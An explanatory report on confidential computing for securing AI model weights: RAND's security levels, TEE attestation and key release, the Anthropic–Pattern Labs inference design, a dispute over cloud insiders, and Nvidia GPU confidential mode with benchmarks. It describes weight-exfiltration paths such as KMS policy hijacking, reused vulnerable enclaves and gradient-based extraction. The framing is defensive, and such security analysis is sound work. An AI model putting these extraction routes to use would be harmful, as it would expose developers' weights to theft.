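# Confidential computing as a protection for AI model weights

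## What RAND recommended for weights in use

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on a machine without letting the machine's operator look inside the program. The processor blocks everything else on the machine from accessing the program's memory. It also issues signed evidence of which code is running, which someone elsewhere can check before sending any secrets. Banks, hospitals and government agencies can use this when they rent cloud machines, and AI companies can use it to protect model weights, the learned numbers that hold a model's abilities.

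Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and the work of gathering data and finding good algorithms. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and needs the model's architecture, which they might work out from the weights.

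### Why ordinary encryption leaves a gap

RAND treats encrypting weights on disk (data at rest) and on the network (data in transit) as basic measures. Neither protects the weights while the model is running. To generate each token, a processor multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text, and the result is useless if the weights are under ordinary encryption. The machine therefore has to decrypt them first, and they stay decrypted in memory, as data in use, until the job ends.

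On an ordinary server, the operating system can read that memory because it manages memory for every program. On a cloud machine, the hypervisor, which is the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones, can read it too. Cloud staff with administrator rights can use either one to read the memory, and so can an intruder who has taken over the software or stolen an administrator's password. A technician with physical access to the machine has additional ways to read it. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) lists cloud engineers and datacenter technicians among the threats, along with outsiders who abuse these workers' credentials or recruit them.

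Owners of some other valuable digital secrets avoid the problem by keeping them offline. Root certificate authorities, for example, can permanently disconnect the keys used to verify websites' identities. OpenAI points out that weights can't be kept offline because nearly all their usefulness comes from answering online requests.

### TEEs, attestation and key release

Confidential computing runs code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which may be a region of memory or a whole virtual machine. The processor isolates and encrypts the TEE, so code inside works on unencrypted data while the host's operating system, hypervisor and operator can read only ciphertext.

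Attestation lets a customer tell a real TEE from an ordinary server presented as one. Without it, isolation would not help much. As the TEE starts, the hardware records hashes (short fingerprints) of the firmware, operating system and application code, and signs them with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A remote verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected values.

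The remaining piece is a key management system (KMS), a service that holds encryption keys and uses or releases them only under set rules. Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll (2026), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, show how the pieces fit together. Their demonstration runs an encrypted machine-learning model on sample health data, inside a cloud virtual machine that Intel's TDX feature turns into a TEE. It goes as follows:

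1. The program in the TEE creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and puts the public one into its request for attestation.
2. Intel's attestation service checks the hardware's signed report and returns a token.
3. The program sends the token to a key broker, which compares the values in it with an approved list.
4. If they match, the broker asks the KMS for the model's decryption key. The KMS applies a policy of its own before handing it over.
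5. The broker encrypts that key so that only the program's private key can open it, and sends it back. The program then decrypts the model inside the TEE.

The cloud host carries all this traffic but never has access to the unencrypted key or model. Bartock and colleagues say this holds only "under normal operation", on a platform with current patches and a configuration that attestation has confirmed. Attestation shows the verifier which code loaded, but not whether that code is sound.

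### Where the recommendation came from

RAND based its report mainly on interviews with 32 experts (31 according to the concluding chapter): six national security officials, six people from the information security industry, fourteen from frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. From these interviews and the literature, RAND compiled 38 ways of stealing weights. It asked the experts how feasible each one was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the strongest states. It then defined five security levels, one per class, and generally placed each defence at the lowest level where the attack it counters becomes feasible.

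A system at Security Level 4 (SL4) can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. These institutions include many of the best state-sponsored hacking groups, and the operations are of a kind that the top countries can carry out more than 100 times a year. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND added that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

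RAND first recommends confidential computing at SL4, "when available", as one of many measures. At that level, it also recommends keeping the weights on physically separate machines, a hardware cap on how much data can leave each year (5 percent of the size of the weights, for example), and four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the others fail completely.

Many experts independently raised the importance of sound, modern security foundations and named confidential computing as the strategic next step for protecting weights. Both points met with "overwhelming agreement". RAND judged that a correct implementation of confidential computing would be a major improvement and was feasible in the near term, but that the technology was nascent and not ready for production as of mid-2024.

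This agreement stands out because the same experts agreed on little else at the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. But RAND does not report how many held each view, and the experts were judging a technology that had only just reached the market for GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Their agreement is good evidence about where to invest, but much weaker evidence about how well the result would withstand an attack.

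### The three conditions for SL4

Confidential computing serves many purposes, and a system can carry the label without keeping weights secret. RAND therefore attached three conditions:

1. The TEE includes protections against physical attacks.
2. A key generated within the TEE, and stored only within the TEE, encrypts the weights.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that the organisation has specified in advance and audited. This code decrypts the weights, runs inference (the computing of an answer) and outputs only the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key or any information that the model does not directly output.

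RAND acknowledged that the GPUs of the time did not meet the first condition, citing Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip. That is a serious weakness in a security level meant to stop state hackers, who can bribe a technician or plant one. Researchers have since carried out physical attacks on TEEs.

The second condition is stricter than the NIST demonstration. There, the model's key lives in a KMS outside the TEE and travels in after attestation. Taken literally, RAND's wording excludes this. The benefit is easy to see: no administrator of a key service can leak a key that the service never had. The costs get no discussion. Somebody still has to deliver the weights to the TEE safely in the first place, and a company with a thousand servers would need a thousand separately encrypted copies, unless the TEEs can share a key among themselves. OpenAI sketched a partial answer, in which each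 GPU has its own cryptographic identity and the owner encrypts the weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. Whether an external KMS can satisfy the purpose of the condition, if not its letter, matters for the inference design that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published in June 2025. (One of the RAND authors, Dan Lahav, was at Pattern Labs.)

On the third condition, a signature shows only who approved a piece of code, so the audit has to establish that the code cannot leak the weights. This is harder than checking that no line copies them to a file. RAND gives two examples in its discussion of SL3. A caller can extract every weight by repeatedly running a seemingly harmless function that returns a single weight by its position. An engineer can also extract the weights through a function that runs the model with any loss function the caller chooses and returns the loss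 (a score of how wrong the model's output is).

### The HSM-like device for SL5

RAND offers two ways of storing weights for SL5. One is a completely isolated network from which no more than 50 gigabytes may leave per month. The other is based on the hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret internally and never outputs it. Certificate authorities, for example, keep their root keys in HSMs, which return signatures on request without releasing the key. RAND proposes a variant for machine learning that protects model weights in the same way.

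The weights exist only inside the SL5 device, whereas SL4 requires only the key to stay inside the TEE and allows the encrypted weights on any suitably protected disk. The device performs only inference and fine-tuning (further training on new data). Its hardware enforces these limits, while SL4 relies on checking the code's signature. A flaw in the signed software would therefore not be enough to extract the weights. RAND considers this design far more robust than its other proposals and expects all production use at SL5 to run on such devices.

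The analogy with root keys has a weak spot. A root key is tiny and does one simple thing. OpenAI notes that existing hardware for guarding keys online supports only limited operations, whereas frontier weights already took up terabytes in 2024 and must work at speed across many chips. RAND knew of no existing implementation and left a list of open questions:

- **Scaling out.** A company that needs more capacity wants to copy the weights to new devices quickly. But any device that can pass its weights to another has an exit for them, and the whole design was meant to remove exits.
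- **Syncing across GPUs.** During training, many GPUs must keep their versions of the weights in step. RAND left open whether and how the device should support this. If it cannot, the company has to train in an isolated network and load the finished weights into the device there.
- **Leakage through gradients and answers.** Fine-tuning works with gradients, numbers that show how a small change would affect the model's error, and gradients depend on the weights.

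In a simple model, a user who sets the gradient at the output and sees the gradient at the input can read the weights directly. If a single layer turns an input *x* into an output *y* = *Wx*, where *W* is the table of weights, then an output gradient *g* produces the input gradient *Wᵀg*. A user who sets *g* to 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else gets back exactly one row of *W*, and can repeat this for every row. Extraction takes more work in real models, which have many layers with nonlinear steps between them. RAND therefore recommends hard limits on the loss function and other fine-tuning settings, strict enough that all the requests in a device's lifetime could not together extract the weights.

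RAND asks for a tamperproof enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules, defines only four levels, with Level 4 the strictest. "Level 6" is presumably a mistake, perhaps for Level 4. Even with the number corrected, a builder would not have a complete specification, because RAND warns that conforming to the standard may not be enough and advises asking national security agencies for guidance.

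### What later work made of it

OpenAI published its post on 3 May 2024, the same month as the RAND report. The first of its six proposed measures was trusted computing for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). OpenAI wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU, and it wanted GPUs that can attest that they are genuine and unaltered. It was no more confident than RAND about timing. It noted that confidential computing on CPUs had a history of vulnerabilities and that success on GPUs was "far from given".

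*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept RAND's five security levels for weights and added a parallel set for the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. These are harder to contain because they also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 RAND report, called on two US research funders, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, to pay for developing the missing hardware, namely confidential computing and remote attestation suited to AI, and components and whole clusters that resist physical attack. Nevo also asked the government to release some of its own anti-tamper technology, which it has sometimes declined to share.

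The most detailed successor is a preliminary standard from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for keeping the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are air-gapped networks, each within a single facility. They are therefore closer to RAND's isolated network than to its HSM-like device. But every accelerator inside them must meet requirements that resemble the three conditions. It must have tamper protection wherever data exists unencrypted, including the compute cores and memory, keep its keys in its own store, out of the host's reach, and run only signed code.

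The draft goes further than RAND did on the last point. Thiergart and colleagues worry about composition attacks, in which a compromised host runs individually authorised and harmless operations in an order that leaks data. Signing every operation does not prevent this. They suggest having firmware verify the whole sequence, or merging operations into larger blocks checked for leaks, but they list the feasibility of both as an open question.

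Thiergart and colleagues also report that the hardware still fell short in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, relied on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code verification, whereas the draft calls for the accelerator to control both itself. Commercial vendors still excluded physical attacks from the threats they defend against, so RAND's first condition remained unmet nearly two years later. Because such features take years to develop, they advise AI companies to approach chip makers while the designs are still open.

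## The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design for confidential inference

RAND's report set conditions for confidential computing but said little about how to build a system that meets them. *Confidential Inference Systems*, published by Pattern Labs and Anthropic in June 2025, describes how a company might build one for inference. Pattern Labs, led by RAND report co-author Dan Lahav, has since renamed itself Irregular. The company presents the paper as going beyond RAND's "brief directions".

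The paper consists of design principles, a reference design and a catalogue of risks. It does not describe a deployed system, and it reports no measurements or test attacks.

### Three parties, two kinds of secret

The design involves three parties. The model owner holds the weights, the data owner (usually the end user) sends prompts and receives answers, and the service provider runs the machines. The service provider may be a cloud company or a customer who wants the model on its own premises. Each party assumes the others might steal from it.

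A system can protect the weights without protecting the user's data, and vice versa. For example, if the provider decrypts a user's prompt at its front end and then passes it to the TEE, the provider can read the prompt but not the weights. To hide the prompt as well, the user's software has to check the TEE's attestation and encrypt the prompt to a key that only the TEE can use. A service sold as "confidential inference" may therefore protect only the weights or only the user's data.

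### How the key reaches the TEE

In the reference design, the provider's host machine runs the TEE alongside ordinary programs that support it. The TEE has no network connection of its own, only a tunnel to the host. The host fetches the encrypted weights from storage and relays every message between the TEE and the outside, so the design has to work even if the host is hostile.

The program inside the TEE is a generic loader. It contains no secrets, because anyone who obtains the program file could extract them. It receives the weights, architecture and keys after it starts. One loader can therefore serve many models and rarely needs to change, which makes it easier to audit.

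The owner encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the KMS. The host copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key into the TEE. The key release then follows the NIST demonstration, but without a separate attestation service or key broker. The TEE includes a fresh public key in its attestation and sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the KMS over a secure connection, which the host relays. The KMS itself checks the attestation against its policy, decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it to the TEE's public key. Only the TEE can then recover the data key and decrypt the weights.

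The host could try to replace the public key with its own to get a data key that it can read. This fails because the hardware's signature covers the public key, so the KMS would detect the change.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that releasing the key by policy changes what a thief needs from "knowing the key" to "having authorization in the KMS API policy". Anyone who can edit that policy can in effect decrypt the weights. The two companies recommend logging every use of the KMS and, for especially risky models, keeping the KMS offline except when a TEE needs to load the weights.

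### Where to put the KMS

The most convenient place to run the KMS is the provider's own cloud, where it may already be able to check attestations from the provider's TEEs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic show the weakness of this arrangement with an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and looks up which key encrypts them. The attacker then edits the key's policy to grant themselves decryption rights, and decrypts the weights. None of this requires compromising the TEE, which works correctly throughout. The provider could do much the same, since it controls the KMS physically and over the network.

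The model owner can instead run the KMS on its own machine, perhaps with a different cloud company. Someone who hijacks the cloud account then can't use it to reach the policy. However, the owner's own administrators can still edit the policy, and someone could bribe or hack them, so the paper's claim that this "eliminates the risk of policy edits by a threat actor" is too strong. This option protects against the provider, but not much against an insider at the AI company. The owner also has to secure a connection over an outside network, protect the keys and check attestations correctly. The last two may be hard engineering problems.

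The remaining option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, next to the loader, where it generates the key and never sends it outside. RAND's second condition is that the key never leaves the TEE, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic read as "effectively requiring this option" for SL4 and SL5.

It is also the hardest option to run. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage and cannot regenerate the same secret random number after a restart. When such a TEE shuts down, its key is lost, and any weights encrypted only under that key can no longer be decrypted. The paper's workaround is a TEE that never shuts down and holds the key in its encrypted memory. This adds complications, and a power cut would still destroy the key.

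The paper also leaves open how several TEEs could share such a key. One TEE could pass the key to another after checking its attestation, but it would need a list of acceptable code. Somebody would have to update that list whenever the software changed, and that person would have the same role as the policy editor. An outside KMS might come close to serving the purpose of RAND's condition if it ran in its own TEE and no single person could change its policy, but the paper does not consider this.

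### Trusting the code inside

The hashes in an attestation are only useful if the parties know which code they correspond to and have good reason to think it does not leak data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all the parties to be able to read the source. The model owner and the provider can own the code jointly, so that each can check that it does not leak the data it wants to protect. If they make the code open source, users can check it too.

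The finished program may still differ from the source. If the model owner builds it, the provider and the users can't be sure the owner hasn't added a function that reveals prompts. If the provider builds it, the model owner has the same worry about the weights. A hacker who controls the build machine could deceive all three parties.

A reproducible build deals with this problem because the same source always produces an identical file, so each party can build the program independently and compare the results. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final TEE image. Where that isn't possible, the parties can run analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or use a program that a third party has built and others have checked.

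The paper also recommends minimizing third-party content, for instance by starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries that the loader needs. But inference for a large model needs a lot of other software, including components whose flaws would endanger the TEE. The paper names the Linux kernel and the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow as examples. The loader may be small enough to audit line by line, but the software underneath it runs to millions of lines. Meeting RAND's third condition, which requires audited code that cannot leak the weights, therefore takes much more work than auditing the loader alone.

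Build tools need the same care. The paper cites a 2016 talk by the security researchers Aumasson and Merino, who showed that Intel's website served utilities for building SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have inserted malware into them.

### The threat model and the two classes of risk

The design assumes an attacker who completely controls every machine, network and storage bucket outside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt the threat model of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which the goal is only to make access to the TEE "not an economically or logically viable attack". That standard is reasonable for ordinary criminals, but a state that wants a model worth billions of dollars can afford attacks that wouldn't be worth the money to anyone else.

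The paper divides the risks by source. Systemic risks come from the parts that the builder buys or relies on, such as the processor, the hypervisor, the accelerator and the cryptography. These parts may contain a vendor's mistake or a flaw that someone planted before delivery. The model owner can do little except install patches promptly and, for SL5, follow RAND's advice to employ a team to look for unknown flaws. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model, but they don't specify which. Their list of systemic risks includes physical attacks on memory, which an SL4 system cannot ignore under RAND's first condition.

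Introduced risks are mistakes in the builder's own system, and the builder can find them through reviews and test attacks. For example, a KMS policy may accept requests from outside the TEE, or the builder may leave a debug mode available that lets outsiders inspect the running program. The TEE software that talks to the KMS may also mishandle malformed replies, and a hostile host can send any number of them.

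The design introduces a risk that is easy to overlook, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". Suppose the owner finds a serious bug in the loader and replaces it with a corrected version, but forgets to remove the old version's hash from the KMS policy. An attacker with a copy of the old version can start it on genuine hardware. Its attestation is accurate and matches the policy, so the KMS releases the key, and the attacker can then exploit the bug to read the weights. The loader's file is not secret, so the owner should assume that attackers have kept every version. Because one loader may serve many models, a single forgotten hash could expose several of them.

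### What the design leaves out

The paper covers the confidentiality of weights only during inference. It excludes training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, and it warns that insecure backups could defeat the whole system.

If a company trains a model outside a TEE, an unencrypted copy of the weights exists before the design can protect them. The paper suggests that the company either harden its training servers and destroy the unencrypted weights as soon as it has encrypted them, or train inside a TEE from the start, so that even its own staff never have direct access. It does not explain how to train inside a TEE. AI companies continue to fine-tune and study their models after release, so many would find it hard to destroy every readable copy. A thief who could attack either would probably choose the research cluster over the inference servers.

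### Whether Anthropic uses it

Anthropic has shown some interest in confidential computing in later publications but has not said in them that it protects its weights this way. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on weights, including a second employee's approval for access, hardware security keys for logging in and rules against writing weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. It does not list TEEs or key release based on attestation. According to the same report, Anthropic's main commercial models run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. These are the settings for which the 2025 paper was written.

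The next Risk Report, in August, also listed ten controls, according to a summary on the blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them. It said its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel chains of exploits, and that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objected to this exclusion because the theft of Anthropic's strongest models could do so much damage. Given the redactions, Anthropic may use more than it lists, but it has publicly ruled out claiming the protection against state attackers that SL4 and SL5 require.

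Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of its safety roadmap, shows that in February 2026 the company considered studying whether it could adopt confidential computing "during the entire lifecycle of model R&D". This study, one of several candidates for ambitious security projects, would have covered training, which the 2025 paper leaves out. In April Anthropic chose two other projects. One was a small-scale trial of working under extreme security, with isolated networks. The other was a way to prove that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which helps to detect tampering but does not prevent copying.

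In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future", according to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026). It also added goals for the physical security of datacenters, because it is building its own. Anthropic will be both the model owner and the service provider there, so confidential inference would be less useful for protecting the weights from an outside cloud company, though it could still protect them from Anthropic's own staff.

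### The dispute over cloud-provider insiders

In autumn 2025, users of the online forum LessWrong argued over whether Anthropic's weights were safe from the companies that host them. The fullest criticism is *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), a November post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Anthropic's strongest models fell under the ASL-3 standard of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in which the company promised to be highly protected against most attackers, including "corporate espionage teams".

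Habryka argued that this must include such teams at Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic's weights are stored in many of their ordinary datacenters. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the team would have virtually unlimited physical access and could extract the weights without much difficulty. Habryka cited the 2025 paper as support, since most of its recommendations were not standard practice in datacenters, and took its framing and timing as a sign that Anthropic's hosts did not follow them.

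Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. He later pointed to a 14 May 2025 policy change that excluded sophisticated insiders from scope. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, agreed that the attack was out of scope and doubted that executives at these companies would approve it.

The argument then moved to the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean Anthropic's own staff. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as those with access to "systems that process model weights", and Habryka estimated that, if this also covered people at the cloud companies, the exemption would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 readers would expect. Karnofsky had in mind people with authorised access to the weights themselves, most of them inside Anthropic, and did not know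 why the policy was worded as it was. On Karnofsky's reading, the exemption does not cover a datacenter manager who has physical access but no authorisation, so Anthropic has to be protected against that manager. Karnofsky's impression was that it was protected, though he was not up to date on all the details. Other forum users objected that cloud companies have their own controls against insiders and that Habryka had not shown these to be inadequate.

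Habryka has the stronger argument about the wording, because the definition covered anyone with access to the machines, which is broader than Karnofsky's reading. Anthropic repeated the definition almost unchanged in February 2026. The technical question remains open, because neither side published evidence about how the cloud companies protect these servers. The 2025 paper can't settle it either, because it describes a design for an ideal system and does not audit an existing one. Habryka did not think a theft was likely, and estimated a chance of about 6 percent that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

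A confidential inference system could make much of this dispute unnecessary, because the model owner would no longer have to trust the provider's staff. But Habryka's scenario involves physical access, so the system would also have to meet RAND's first condition.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard format for key-release rules, for AI companies whose customers want to run a model on their own infrastructure. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) that the manifest identifies a set of weights and lists the software and hardware evidence that a key broker must receive before it releases the key. The model's builder and the broker's operator both sign the manifest. The TEE must renew its authorisation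 regularly, or stop serving the model and wipe the key. Renewal lets the builder cut off a TEE after the key has been released, which the 2025 paper does not spell out. But the key comes from a broker outside the TEE, so the format does not strictly meet RAND's second condition.

OPAQUE says that it has run the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demo shows much less. It runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026). The 91 public tests check the logic of the rules but skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. When Siddique ran the demo, the broker released the key to the approved software and refused it to a modified version. This confirms that the rules work as written, but a builder would still have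 to test them on the hardware it plans to use.

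## How GPUs are brought inside the protected boundary, and at what cost

A TEE on a CPU covers the processor and its memory, but large models do their arithmetic on accelerators such as GPUs, which are separate chips with their own memory. The weights therefore have to leave the CPU TEE's protection before the model can run. Weights, prompts and answers usually travel between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between the parts of a server. On an ordinary server, the host's administrator can read the GPU's memory through this connection, and a technician can attach an analyser to it and record the traffic.

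### Two approaches to accelerators

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to close this gap. One is native support, where the accelerator has its own TEE. The accelerator decrypts data only in its private memory, encrypts whatever it sends out, disables its debugging features and attests to its own state.

Native support can use one TEE or two. With one, only the accelerator can obtain the key to the weights, and the CPU passes along ciphertext it can't read. With two, a TEE on the CPU decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the accelerator. The single-TEE design comes closer to meeting RAND's second condition, that the key never leaves the TEE that uses it. It also has fewer points of failure, since with two TEEs a break in either one exposes the weights.

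The other approach is to bridge an accelerator without such features to the CPU's TEE. The hardware can ensure that only the TEE reaches the accelerator, for instance by reserving certain processor cores for that traffic. Alternatively, the builder can treat a whole virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. This is simpler, but it puts an entire operating system inside the boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight" because data travels from the CPU to the accelerator unencrypted. The builder would still need to add memory encryption and isolation inside the accelerator and disable its debugging features.

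### How Nvidia's version works

Nvidia's GPUs natively support confidential computing with two TEEs. Nvidia released this support for the H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, as early access in July 2023 and for general use in February 2024, according to the version history of the white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For this, the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, and Nvidia's driver runs inside that machine.

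Much of the GPU's firmware is secret. Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed how it works by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting messages to the chip and comparing the results with Nvidia's patents. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, describe the H100 in most detail. Together with the white paper, their study gives this sequence:

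1. The operator turns on confidential mode and resets the GPU. As the chip starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on each piece of firmware before running it.
2. The GPU sets aside most of its memory as a protected region and blocks the host from reading it over PCIe. It also hides most of its control registers, the small storage cells through which a host normally manages a GPU.
3. The driver and the GPU carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a way for two parties to agree on a secret over a line that others can read. From this secret they derive separate keys for different channels and directions, 44 in all on the H100.
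4. The confidential virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret that Nvidia burned into the chip during manufacture. A verifier checks the report much as it would a CPU's, against reference values that Nvidia publishes, and makes sure that Nvidia has not revoked the GPU's certificates. Programs can run on the GPU only after this step.
5. To load the weights, software in the virtual machine encrypts them with a session key and places them in a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both chips can reach. The GPU copies the ciphertext over PCIe, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into the protected region. Answers return the same way.
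6. When the job ends, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory before another customer can use it.

Gu and colleagues tested the second step by reading all 16 megabytes of the H100's register space from the host, four bytes at a time. About 8 percent of the positions returned a non-zero value in normal mode, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. Nvidia doesn't document what most of those 1,042 positions are for, and the researchers asked the company to explain why they remain visible.

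In confidential mode, the GPU also disables its performance counters and hardware debugging port. Engineers use the counters to find out why a program is slow, but an attacker could use them to infer what the program is doing. Nvidia offers a separate development mode with the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

Because the CPU and GPU each have a TEE, a model owner's key service needs valid evidence about both before it releases the key. If it checked only the CPU's report, the virtual machine might pass the weights to an unprotected GPU. Nvidia explains in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* that its attestation service checks both sets of evidence together.

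### Weights in the GPU's memory

The weights are in plaintext once they reach the H100's protected region. Gu and colleagues say that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory for the GPU to process them. A CPU TEE encrypts its main memory because the memory chips are separate from the processor, and someone could tap the wires between them. The H100's memory shares a package with the processor, and Nvidia does not encrypt it. Its protection depends on the chip blocking outside access and on the difficulty of opening the package without destroying it.

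Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write instead that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor. They measured speed and took the security as given, so their statement is not evidence that Blackwell encrypts its memory.

Nvidia's documents don't make clear whether the B200, the Blackwell chip in the benchmark, encrypts its on-package memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt "GPU memories" but never say that these include the B200's. In release notes from the same month, Nvidia (2025) describes memory encryption for only one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000, whose memory chips are outside the package. Weights are therefore probably in plaintext on the B200 too. If so, RAND's first condition, protection against physical attacks, depends on how hard the package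 is to open and probe, and Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

### What Blackwell adds

A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so its owner splits it across several, which exchange intermediate results over a fast connection called NVLink. On Hopper, eight GPUs can serve one confidential virtual machine, but the traffic between them is unencrypted, which Gu and colleagues attribute to performance. Someone with access to the links could read or alter that traffic. Most of it is not weights, but it depends on the weights and on the users' prompts.

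Blackwell encrypts these links in hardware, but software support took longer. In August 2025, Nvidia's release notes still limited each confidential virtual machine to one B200, although the white paper from that month already described a mode for eight. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid could run eight B200s with encrypted links.

Another planned improvement would remove the bounce buffers. Under a standard called TDISP, the virtual machine can let a verified GPU access its private memory, and hardware encrypts the PCIe link between them. The CPU, the GPU and the software all have to support this. Nertney and Mandakolathur list it as an option for Blackwell, but it was not yet available on the system that Asad and Grunseid tested.

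### How much speed it costs

The GPU still multiplies unencrypted numbers in confidential mode, so the arithmetic takes no longer. The delays come from moving data and commands between chips. To measure them, Asad and Grunseid ran each workload on the same server, GPUs and disks, once with confidential computing on and once with it off, and restarted the machine between runs. An early test without these controls had shown a 16 percent performance loss for a workload whose true loss was 2 percent.

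| Workload on B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One GPU, patched software | about 1% or less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, long answers | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | 14% |
| One GPU, unpatched software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10 to 13%, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The figures for long answers come from MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, which handled 32 requests at once, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. Asad and Grunseid repeated these tests five times for each setting and ran the eight-GPU series twice, finding losses of 2.8 and 3.6 percent. Most of their other results come from single runs, which can be off by about two percentage points. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced the loss because less encrypted traffic passed between chips, and the four still delivered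 94 percent of the eight-GPU speed.

The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. With 256 tokens of output instead of 2,048, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14 percent.

The large losses on one GPU have a different cause, which is the copying of each finished token back to the CPU. Serving software normally does this while the GPU works on the next token. In confidential mode, the program has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker, which removed nearly all of the loss. They report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, the same as without protection. The improvement is therefore not just an effect of model size, although they measured the patched software on a model about nine times as large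 as the one that had lost 34 to 39 percent, and fixed delays matter less when each step takes longer.

Nvidia's own test used the B300, a later Blackwell chip, and a model with 397 billion parameters. Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal speed, but only two of the fourteen settings in its table reach that figure. Losses range from 1.0 to 7.5 percent and average just under 4 percent. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting small losses, but their results for well-configured inference are similar, and they publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

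### Two worked examples

Encryption slows the PCIe link most when the weights are being loaded. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes per second for large transfers to one GPU. At that speed, a terabyte of weights takes 100 seconds to load. A B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the owner would spread the model over eight GPUs. If each GPU loads its 125 gigabytes at the same time, loading takes 12.5 seconds.

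The second figure assumes that the GPUs don't slow each other down, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. Elsewhere they give a lower speed of 3.5 gigabytes per second, against 51.6 without protection, and don't explain the difference. At the lower speed, eight GPUs would need about 36 seconds. Either delay is minor for a server that then runs for days. The slower transfer matters more if the owner keeps part of the model in the CPU's memory and sends it to the GPUs during each request.

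The other example concerns commands. For every token, the CPU launches a long series of small programs on the GPU. Each launch takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, because the command passes through an encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid built a synthetic test that imitates one step of text generation with 181 launches. The expected delay is

181 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

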